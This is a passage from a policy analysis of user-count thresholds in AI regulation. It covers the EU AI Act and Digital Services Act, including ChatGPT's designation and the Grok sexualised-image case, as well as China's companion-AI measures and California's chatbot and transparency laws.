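The model passes the trigger by 20,000 users, but the total counts some people twice. Suppose 30,000 people use both the chat app and firm B's chat page, and 10,000 of the company's employees use the chat app at home. The chat app is also counted as one of firm A's 6,000 customers because it rents the model from A. Without these duplicates, the total is 2,979,999, just below the trigger. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible. Here it is only 1.3 per cent, so it would rarely change the result unless a model was very close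 to the trigger.

Missing users could be a bigger problem. Suppose 400 of firm B's customers are small apps with 2,000 users each. None of them reaches the reporting threshold, so their 800,000 users are counted as 400 customers. Another 50,000 people run downloaded copies of the model on their own computers, and nobody reports them. The true number of users would then be about 3.83 million, 27 per cent more than the reported total.

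The study warns that API figures can understate how many people use a model, sometimes substantially. Its remedy is a separate report from whoever runs the app, which works for the large chat app but not for the 400 small ones. Röttger and colleagues also suggest extra thresholds so that companies need not report interfaces with very few users, which would save work but leave out more people. A regulator could count some of the missing users by requiring hosting firms to ask each business customer roughly how many users it has.

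### Open models

Röttger and colleagues exclude people who run a model only for themselves, because they think such people are too few to matter when the trigger is in the millions and that making them report would be impractical. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a year-long survey of internet-visible servers that run open models through the program Ollama, gives some indirect support for the first reason. The survey recorded 18.7 million observations of models, spread over thousands of model names. From July 2025 the most common was smollm2:135m, a tiny model by current standards. Self-hosted use therefore seems to be scattered over many models. However, the survey could record the same server many times, and it could not measure how many people used each server or what ran on machines that are not exposed to the internet.

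Hosting firms matter more, because one model can have many hosts. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests made in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that connects users to hosts of open models. Of the 29 hosts AI Ping listed, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. A regulator might therefore need about two dozen reports to get the total for one popular model, before counting any of the apps built on it. Five of the 16 model families compared received 87 per cent of requests. This fits the expectation in the study that a few models have most of the users, although the sample comes from a single service and measures requests, not people.

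Some firms operate between the hosts and the apps. *State of AI* (2026) describes OpenRouter as a hub for requests to many open and closed models. A hosting firm could count OpenRouter as a single customer, even though OpenRouter serves apps that have their own users. If an app does not report its users, the count omits them.

It is also not obvious which users to count together. Li and colleagues point out that hosts can offer the same model with different safety filters or in compressed form, so its behaviour may vary between hosts. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. A host could give an open model a strong political slant with far less compute. If the regulator used the same rule for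 counting, it would add the slanted version's users to those of the original, even though the two give different answers. Another study in the JRC collection proposes identifying new models by changes in their behaviour, which would suit this threat model better.

It is also unclear who would owe the extra duties. In the study, the hosts report user numbers, but the Act places the duties for a model with systemic risk on its provider, usually the developer. The developer in the example could cross the threshold because of a chat app that it has no contract with, and it could not reduce the number of users because the weights are already public.

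### Models that change faster than the count

Developers often replace the model behind a chatbot after a few months. If a model launches in January and passes the trigger in its first full month, the authority learns this in March at the earliest. By the time the developer has assessed the risks, it may have moved its users to a new model whose official count starts at zero.

The Commission's guidelines would reduce this problem. Orrick explains that under them, a model remains the same model when its original provider develops it further from the same large pre-training run. The user count would therefore carry over to an update if the authority used the same definition. But the study's example of a model is a single dated version of GPT-4o. Counting by version would also split the users of a popular model family into smaller groups, since Li and colleagues found that people keep using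 older versions after newer ones come out.

A model built on a new pre-training run would still start with a user count of zero. Counting the product's users would avoid this, because a chatbot keeps its users when the model behind it changes. Röttger and colleagues count by model because that is what the Act regulates.

Products that choose a model for the user create another difficulty. Some send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a better one, often without telling the user. Suppose someone sends 20 requests in a month, and the product splits them 8, 7 and 5 among three models. This person counts as a user of all three models if N is 3, but of none if N is 10. A high N would thus let a developer keep each model's count down by spreading requests over more models. Heim and Koessler rated user numbers as difficult to evade, but that is truer of a whole service than of one model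 within it. A low N is better here, even though it counts more casual users.

A model could also lose its status when its use falls. Röttger and colleagues want the authority to reassess models regularly, for example every month. A model with 3.1 million users in March, 2.9 million in April and 3.05 million in May would enter the stricter group, leave it and enter it again. A developer can't sensibly set up a risk assessment process for March and drop it in April. Röttger and colleagues suggest that a company above the reporting threshold should have to keep reporting until it shows that it has fallen below it. They propose no such rule for the trigger for the stricter group, but the authority could easily add one, for example by ending a model's status only after six months below 3 million users.

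Losing the status makes more sense under a user count than under the Act's present definition, which can lift the duties on a model merely because competitors have built better ones. With a user count, the duties would end because fewer people were exposed to the model.

### Whether the duties would fit

Classifying a model for its reach is only useful if the resulting duties reduce the harm. Röttger and colleagues checked whether the duties in the third draft of the Code of Practice, the latest when they wrote, would do so. Some duties, such as protecting the weights from theft, mainly addressed dangerous capabilities, but most were general enough to work for reach as well. For instance, a developer could include bias tests in the risk report it must send to the AI Office. The drafters had not written the duties with reach in mind, though. They had deliberately limited their main list of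 risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities and put discrimination and harm to democratic processes in a secondary list.

The European Commission's final *Safety & Security Chapter* includes the number of end-users among the possible sources of systemic risk. But a political slant that ordinary models share would probably not count as a systemic risk, because the chapter keeps the AI Act's requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer whose model was classified as having systemic risk because of its 100 million users could therefore have to test whether it could help with biological weapons, but not test it for the slant.

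Other parts of the Code would also require less of an ordinary model. A developer does not have to protect a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little. The developer can also skip independent outside evaluation if the model is similar enough to one already assessed as safe. That comparison covers capabilities, known tendencies and safeguards, but includes no separate test of how many more people use the new model. A reach trigger would therefore need some duties of its own, starting with regular tests for bias on the topics people ask about.

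### Reservations about the proposal

Röttger and colleagues do not recommend that the Commission adopt a reach trigger. They warn that one based solely on reach would cover weaker models and more companies, and could draw attention away from the capabilities that some people consider the most critical risk. It could also be politically contentious, because some governments regard bias as a social or political matter rather than a technical safety problem. A regulator would have to decide what counts as a slanted answer about immigration or taxes, which is much harder to agree on than whether a model can help build a weapon.

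The third reservation is that the regulator would need more capacity, including experts on social effects as well as on security. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, even though they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the systemic-risk duties. A reach trigger would add monthly figures from hundreds of companies. Collecting the figures would take little work, but assessing the models that cross the trigger would take much more, and the office already has other work. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of the office's new powers came from incidents at AI laboratories.

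The legal basis is also uncertain. The study argues that using reach is legally feasible, partly because Recital 111 refers to a model's impact "due to its reach". But the study leaves out the start of that sentence, which reads "Since systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities" on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The recital is therefore weaker support for classifying a model with ordinary capabilities as a systemic risk.

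Röttger and colleagues also leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand monthly user figures. Article 91 lets the Commission require documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report. That may be enough to get figures from a company like OpenAI about its own products. The power probably does not extend to a hosting firm or an employer that runs somebody else's model, since neither is normally the model's provider under the Act. In the example, the developer of the open model hosts nothing itself, so the Commission could ask it for a user count and get none.

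## The Digital Services Act applied to Grok and ChatGPT

The AI Act has no settled method for counting a model's users, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), already relies on user counts, though for services rather than models. The DSA regulates social networks, marketplaces, search engines and other online services, and places its heaviest duties on those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

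The EU adopted the DSA shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nobody designed its threshold of 45 million users for chatbots. Two cases have since tested it. X already had the DSA's heaviest duties when its users got the chatbot Grok to make huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. ChatGPT had well over 45 million users for at least ten months before the European Commission placed it under the same duties.

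### From a user count to a set of duties

Online platforms and search engines must publish their own figures for average monthly EU users at least every six months. Once a service reaches 45 million, the Commission can designate it as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine, and the company then has four months to comply with the extra duties. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) counts 28 designated services.

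Article 34 requires the company to assess the systemic risks of its service every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Under Article 35, it must take reasonable and proportionate measures to reduce them. An independent auditor checks the company's compliance under Article 37, and Article 40 gives outside researchers access to data. A breach can cost the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

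"Systemic risk" has a broader meaning in the Digital Services Act than in the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. These risks need not come from advanced capabilities. If old and new chatbots give dangerous medical advice equally often, that advice probably falls outside the AI Act's definition, but it could count as a risk to physical well-being on a designated service.

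Under the DSA, a service loses its designation only after a full year below 45 million users. The proposal for counting a model's users has no such rule for models whose use falls.

Above the threshold, a service's size makes little formal difference to its duties. Roblox, a gaming platform, declared 46.6 million users and got the same list of duties as ChatGPT, which had more than three times as many.

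### ChatGPT as a search engine

OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in October 2025, and 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. There is no public sign that OpenAI has challenged the decision in court, and the usual time limit of two months and ten days has passed.

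These figures leave out people who only chat. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. That fits ChatGPT when it searches the web, but not when it answers only from what the model learned in training. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the search users as only some of ChatGPT's EU users and points out that most people know it as a chatbot.

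The other available label was "platform". Platform law generally protects a company from liability for material that its users upload. Applying that label to a chatbot would have implied that the model's answers were somebody else's content, as Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. The label also fits poorly because the DSA defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, whereas a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person.

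Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine may leave much of its use uncovered, though. Stan gives the example of a local election. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, but it may not apply when they discuss whom to vote for, even though a small slant in those discussions, repeated across millions of users, could affect the result. Long emotional conversations, like those some people had with GPT-4o, may also be uncovered because they do not require a web search.

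Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and from "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine think could include the chat function. This reading is reasonable because the user sees a single window and the same model writes the answer whether or not it has searched. OpenAI could hardly assess how the model describes a candidate when it cites a news site without also assessing how it describes that candidate when it hasn't searched.

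The Commission's designation of Snapchat is a precedent on the other side, because it covered the social network and not the messaging. But the comparison is not very close, since messages on Snapchat come from other users, while OpenAI's model generates ChatGPT's replies. Neither the Commission nor a court has settled the question.

Even if the duties do extend to chat, the user count leaves out people who only chat. Suppose 100 million people in the EU use a chatbot every month, but only 40 million of them ask something that makes it search the web. If only those 40 million were counted, as in ChatGPT's count, the chatbot would fall below the threshold. Its developer could also lower the count by making the model search less often, which would probably make its answers worse.

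Google Search is a designated search engine, so Google already has to assess the AI Overviews that appear above its results. Google's separate Gemini app and Anthropic's Claude do not appear to be designated. To designate either, the Commission would have to identify a function that counts as a search engine or a platform and show that this function has at least 45 million users.

### The cost of acting after uptake

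In October 2025, OpenAI declared 120.4 million users for ChatGPT's search function, 2.7 times the Digital Services Act's threshold for designation. Its next published figure was almost a third higher. Because of the ten months until designation and the four months allowed for compliance, the duties will begin more than fourteen months after the October declaration.

Most of this delay came from classifying the service, not from counting its users. Slaughter and May describe a continuing debate about whether a generative AI assistant could be a search engine. The length of the debate is hard to explain, since Vermeulen and Lemoine note that both the Commission and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024. A law that applied to any AI service above a certain number of users would avoid this debate.

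Two smaller delays would remain under any such law. A six-month average lags behind the current number of users when a product is growing quickly, and companies need some time to prepare. During those months a company can make large changes without having to assess them first. For example, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before the designation. A designated service would have had to consider whether the change was likely to have a critical impact on its risks and, if so, assess them before launch. OpenAI will now have to include its advertising system in its first risk assessment, after people have been using it for months.

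The delay is mostly a problem at the start. Once the Commission has designated a service, the company must assess important new features before launching them, so only the earlier changes that made the service popular are not covered.

The public will have to wait longer than the Commission to see OpenAI's assessment. The DSA lets a company withhold its risk report until three months after it receives the auditor's report, and the first audit can take a year. ChatGPT's first risk report might therefore not appear until the spring of 2028.

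Researchers may learn something sooner by requesting data. Vetted researchers studying systemic risks can request internal data, and others, including those at non-profit organisations, can request data that is publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using the route for internal data to study whether Google's AI Overviews reduce visits to news sites. For ChatGPT, access to internal data matters far more than access to public data, because nearly all of its conversations are private.

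### How many images Grok made

The Commission had designated X in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, so X did not have ChatGPT's timing problem. By late 2025, X users could ask Grok's public account to alter posted photographs. Many asked it to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or show them in sexual positions, and the account posted the results publicly.

Requests surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI owned X and made Grok, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

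Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's figures. The non-profit AI Forensics collected another 20,000 images, mostly from before the surge, and Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* describes that sample.

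| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 4.4 million, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% of 4.6 million, or 3.0 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% of a sample of 20,000 |

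The estimates differ largely because the groups counted different things. Conger and colleagues counted only women and chose a conservative figure, whereas CCDH counted everybody and classed an image as sexualised if the person wore underwear or swimwear. In Bouchaud's sample, 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. They made up roughly 43 per cent of all the images, close to the 41 per cent that Conger and colleagues found. The estimate of about two million sexualised images of women therefore seems fairly reliable, although it includes everything from bikinis to explicit poses. The groups classified images by what they showed, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the people in them had consented.

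The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. Suzanne Vergnolle, who has studied the case under the DSA, uses the 23,000 figure for child sexual abuse material, which is a legal category. CCDH's classification, however, relied on AI-assisted judgements of how old people looked.

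### What a large platform added

Making these images did not require a frontier model. Small websites and apps had offered similar tools for years, and Euronews (2026) reports more than 705 million worldwide downloads of deepfake pornography apps. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok produced about forty times as many sexualised images of women in nine days as the forum had videos, though a picture of someone in a bikini is not equivalent to a pornographic video.

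The best evidence that distribution mattered is that Grok's output rose fourteenfold after 31 December. Grok could already alter photographs in this way in the last week of December, so a new capability does not explain the rise. Musk's post advertised the tool to a huge audience, and every public reply then showed other users what they could ask for. The rise doesn't prove that Grok caused all the additional harm, because the count covers every kind of image and some users might otherwise have gone to another site. But many of them had probably never looked for such a site, and on X they only had to write a reply.

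Publication also made the harm worse, because Grok's account posted its images publicly on a network where the woman depicted and people who knew her might have accounts. If somebody had made the image on a private app, she might never have learned of it.

The tool was also easier to stop because one company controlled it. On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week X said it would block requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. At that point the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

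A user threshold does not directly affect the small sites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. For eight of them, all women, manipulated images were live on a site. Another 22 appeared on pages with a link to an undressing app next to the politician's portrait or biography.

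Shultz and colleagues conclude that most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. They are right about the gap in the law, but their search does not show where most of the harm is, because they chose sites already known for this kind of material and did not compare them with X.

### Whether X's duty to assess new features worked

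X should have assessed Grok's risks before launching it, as Article 34 requires for features likely to have a critical impact. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X's three annual risk reports never mention or assess Grok as a risk. One report calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classifies its spread as low risk.

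Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and found that Grok comes in three variants, each of which she considers either part of X's service or a related system. On her view, X had to include them, though X might argue that Grok is a separate product. ChatGPT's chat function may also depend on the phrase "related systems", so the Commission's interpretation of it in the Grok case could also decide how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers.

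The company seems to have done little to make up for the missing assessment. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

The Commission opened a formal case on 26 January 2026. The case examines whether X properly assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before deployment (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). By early December, the Commission had not decided whether X broke the law, but the duty had already failed to prevent the harm. X imposed its restrictions only after Grok had posted millions of images and several governments had begun investigations.

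The threshold worked, since X had the right duties at the right time. The weakness was that X decided what to put in its own assessment, and nobody made it add Grok before the harm occurred. A different trigger, such as a compute threshold, would not have solved this, because X could still have left Grok out of the same report.

A case against Meta suggests that the Commission is slow to correct weak assessments. The Commission opened the case in April 2024, and on 3 December 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can still respond before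 any fine.

Independent researchers might have raised the alarm earlier with better access. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his research into AI-generated sexual images on the platform, a problem that went well beyond Grok. Conger and colleagues got their count of Grok's images, which were public, from a commercial analytics company that collects posts. Nobody could count harmful ChatGPT conversations this way because those are private.

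### Where the DSA and the AI Act overlap

The AI Act also covers Grok and ChatGPT, and its drafters wanted to avoid making companies do the same work twice. Under recital 118, a model embedded in a designated platform or search engine is subject to the DSA's risk-management rules. The regulator should then presume that the provider has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover.

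This is sensible for a risk such as election misinformation, which an Article 34 assessment must already cover. It should not excuse a developer from testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because DSA assessments deal with the effects of an online service and rarely require that kind of test. A company could still argue that such a risk falls under "public security", which the DSA lists.

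The presumption is also only as reliable as the assessment behind it. If the Commission applied it to X without checking the reports, it would credit X with assessing Grok, which the reports did not cover. The Commission could refuse to apply the presumption, since it appears only in a recital.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. One amendment gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over AI systems that are designated platforms or search engines, or are built into one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that these services matter because of their "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms". The number of users thus decides which authority enforces the AI Act, although it doesn't change the duties.

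The amendment makes little practical difference for ChatGPT and Grok. The other half of the AI Office's powers covers any system whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Both chatbots meet that test regardless of how many users they have. Reach matters more for a large social network that builds its assistant on another company's model, because a national authority might otherwise supervise the assistant.

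Under recital 32 of the amending regulation, a company's DSA risk assessment, safeguards and audit are the "first point of entry" for examining AI inside a designated service. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, and the officials who enforce the DSA may ask for its opinion. But an authority that obtains information under one law may use it to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If X's DSA file contained evidence that Grok also broke the AI Act, the AI Office might have to collect that evidence again. The authorities must also take account of each other's fines for the same conduct.

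The Commission is still working out the procedure. In October it published draft rules on how companies can see the evidence against them and on the time limit for fines. According to Rijo, certain investigative steps would restart the five-year limit, up to a maximum of ten years. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of 2026.

### A ban that applies at any size

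The same amending law prohibits AI systems for making sexual deepfakes. Parliament and the member states agreed on it on 7 May 2026, and it has applied since 2 December. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), it adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, one concerning intimate material made without consent and the other concerning child sexual abuse material. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* puts the maximum fine for a company at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

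A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for making such material, as the undressing apps do. It also breaks the ban if it offers a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material because it lacks reasonable safeguards, which is closer to the case against Grok. People who use a system to make the material also break the law, even if the system was meant for something else.

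The ban applies regardless of user numbers or training compute, so it covers Grok and a website with a thousand visitors equally. This works because legislators could name the prohibited function in advance. They could not write a similar ban on slightly slanted advice from a chatbot, because giving advice is lawful and useful, and any harm depends on what the advice says and how many people receive it.

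For adults, the ban applies only to realistic images that show exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, which is narrower than the public complaints about Grok. Many of the three million images in CCDH's estimate may fall outside it, since CCDH counted people in swimwear and underwear. X still has to deal with such images under the DSA, because Article 34 covers effects on well-being and gender-based violence even where an image is legal. A small site that makes only bikini pictures has no such duty to assess them.

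Enforcing the ban against small sites will be difficult. A day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The Commission has turned to the large companies through which people find such tools, asking Apple, Google and Meta how they stop the apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Shultz and colleagues want legal duties for the rest of the supply chain as well, including payment providers, hosting companies and domain registrars. They also want search engines to remove every result for a site once authorities have seized its domain.

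## User-count triggers in China and California

A companion app is a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. It can have a few hundred thousand devoted users and still be far below the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. China's rules for companion apps have a threshold of 100,000 monthly users, and California's have no minimum. California also had a threshold of one million users for companies whose AI generates images, video or audio, but dropped it 59 days after the law took effect.

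### China: one assessment at launch, another at 100,000 users

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation of the final text. The Measures cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. A general chatbot could therefore be covered if it also acts as a confidant.

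Under Article 22, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office in any of these situations:

- It launches a human-like service or adds such functions to an existing one.
- New technology significantly changes the service.
- The service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- The service poses risks that could affect national security or the public interest.
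- The authorities specify some other situation.

Many accounts of these rules describe the December 2025 draft, but the user figures are the same in both versions, as a summary of the draft by the law firm Han Kun (2025) shows. The user threshold doesn't depend on the model's capability or training compute, so a company running a two-year-old open model has to file at the same number of users as one running a frontier model.

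China's threshold of 100,000 users is about one in 14,000 people there, whereas the Digital Services Act's is about one in ten people in the EU. But for a new service in China, reaching 100,000 users only adds another assessment, because the launch duty already applies before the service has any users.

That later assessment is still useful because it can draw on evidence that didn't exist at launch. Article 23 requires the provider to examine how many users it has, how old they are, how long they spend on the service, and how it handles complaints and users in crisis. The provider would have to guess at most of this on launch day, but once the app has 100,000 monthly users, it can check, for example, how many of them talk to it for five hours a day. The Measures thus largely avoid the delay that is the main weakness of a reach trigger.

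Apps launched before 15 July may face their first assessment at 100,000 users. The Measures set no higher threshold and no schedule for repeating the assessment. An app could perhaps grow from 100,000 users to 10 million without filing again, although provincial offices review the reports every year and can order a new assessment.

Many other duties apply from the first user. If someone shows signs of suicidal intent, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and it may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. Providers also need moderation staff and tools suited to the service's type, size and kinds of users, so larger services must do more even though this duty has no fixed user threshold.

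The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for violations that harm people's life or health. Losing access to users would cost most companies far more. The authorities can order a provider to stop the service, and app stores must check that an app has completed its assessment and can refuse to list one that hasn't. Low thresholds cover small providers that a regulator may never have heard of, and the app-store check helps with this problem because a store deals with every app it lists.

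It is too early to judge how well the Measures work. Two weeks after they took effect, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute was still calling for supporting standards and better coordination between agencies, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

### California's threshold of one million

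The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. Its wording does not require those users to be Californians. A later law, AB 853, postponed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

The Act is meant to help people recognise AI-generated content. Companies it covers must provide a free tool for checking whether their systems made or altered an image, video or sound recording. They must also put a hidden, machine-readable mark in what their systems generate and let users add a visible label. Text is exempt, according to the National Law Review, so these duties don't apply to written advice, however many people receive it.

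On 30 September 2026 California enacted SB 1000, which immediately removed the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act now applies to any person who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1000*, had listed the removal among several "minor adjustments", but it could extend the Act to very many small developers.

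There is a good argument for removing the threshold. The damage a fake image does depends on how many people see it, which has little to do with how many people use the generator. Someone can make an image with a tool that has 500 users and post it on a network with 500 million. Exempting small generators also makes labels less informative, since a forger can use an exempt one. A user count makes more sense for the services that spread the images, and AB 853 set a separate threshold of two million monthly users for large online platforms.

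The one-million-user threshold did not last long enough to show whether companies would limit their user numbers to stay below it. There is a little evidence about compliance among the large companies it covered. Sixteen days after the Act took effect, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that detection tools were missing. This is an enforcement problem, and extending the same duty to thousands of smaller developers will make it harder to solve.

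### California's companion chatbot laws

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and has never had a user minimum. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines an operator as anyone who offers a platform for such chatbots in California, so the law applies even to an operator with one user there.

Every operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. Operators must also tell people they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

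Because the law has no threshold to narrow it, its reach depends heavily on how it defines a companion chatbot. The system must give human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. This is a kind of capability, but an ordinary model can have it. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. The definition's scope is unclear even for simpler products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* raises the case of a bot that has repeated conversations with the same customer.

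California has since added to SB 243. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. But on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported the bill, as Lecher (2026) notes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

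Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must reduce those risks. By default, children can use the chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Its memory of past conversations is also off by default, with some exceptions for children aged 16 and over. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. An operator that excludes children must verify ages and publish how it does so, but is exempt from most of the other duties.

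These duties have no user minimum either. Only the independent audits have a size threshold, which is based on revenue. Operators with less than $500 million in gross annual revenue are exempt until 2032. American Innovators Network, an industry group, had objected that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The version before that committee in July would have required an audit every year, but the final law requires one every two years, starting in 2029 for chatbots already on the market.

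### An app with 80,000 users

Suppose a start-up launches a companion app that gains 80,000 monthly active users in each of the EU, China and California. It has 300,000 registered accounts in each place and revenue of $5 million a year. Its users are intensely attached to their chatbots and spend an average of two hours a day with them. Some are 15 years old. The app also creates pictures of its characters with the company's own image generator.

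| Law | Does it cover the app? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, duties for very large services | No | None |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes | Assessment at launch, crisis intervention, reminders every two hours, no virtual partners for minors |
| California AI Transparency Act, before SB 1000 | No | None |
| California AI Transparency Act, now | Yes, for the pictures | Labels and a checking tool |
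| SB 243 | Yes | Suicide and self-harm protocol, notice that the chatbot is AI, annual reports from July 2027 |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Yes, because it admits minors | Risk assessment before release, time limits and other protections for children, but no audit before 2032 |

The app has less than 0.2 per cent of the users it would need to reach the EU threshold, but its 80,000 users together spend 160,000 hours a day on it. A service with 45 million monthly users would have the same total if each spent about six minutes a month on it. A count of monthly users does not measure how intensively people use a service.

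The start-up could avoid most of Adam's Law by excluding minors. SB 243's suicide protocol would still cover its adult users, but neither California law would limit how dependent they become. The Chinese Measures prohibit providers from inducing emotional dependence in users of any age and require a pop-up reminder when someone seems addicted.

Even so, the strongest protections in the Measures are for minors and older people. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups and want a person's mental condition to count as well. Considering mental condition too would identify people at risk better than age alone, but providers would need to collect very sensitive information to do so.

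### How low a threshold should be

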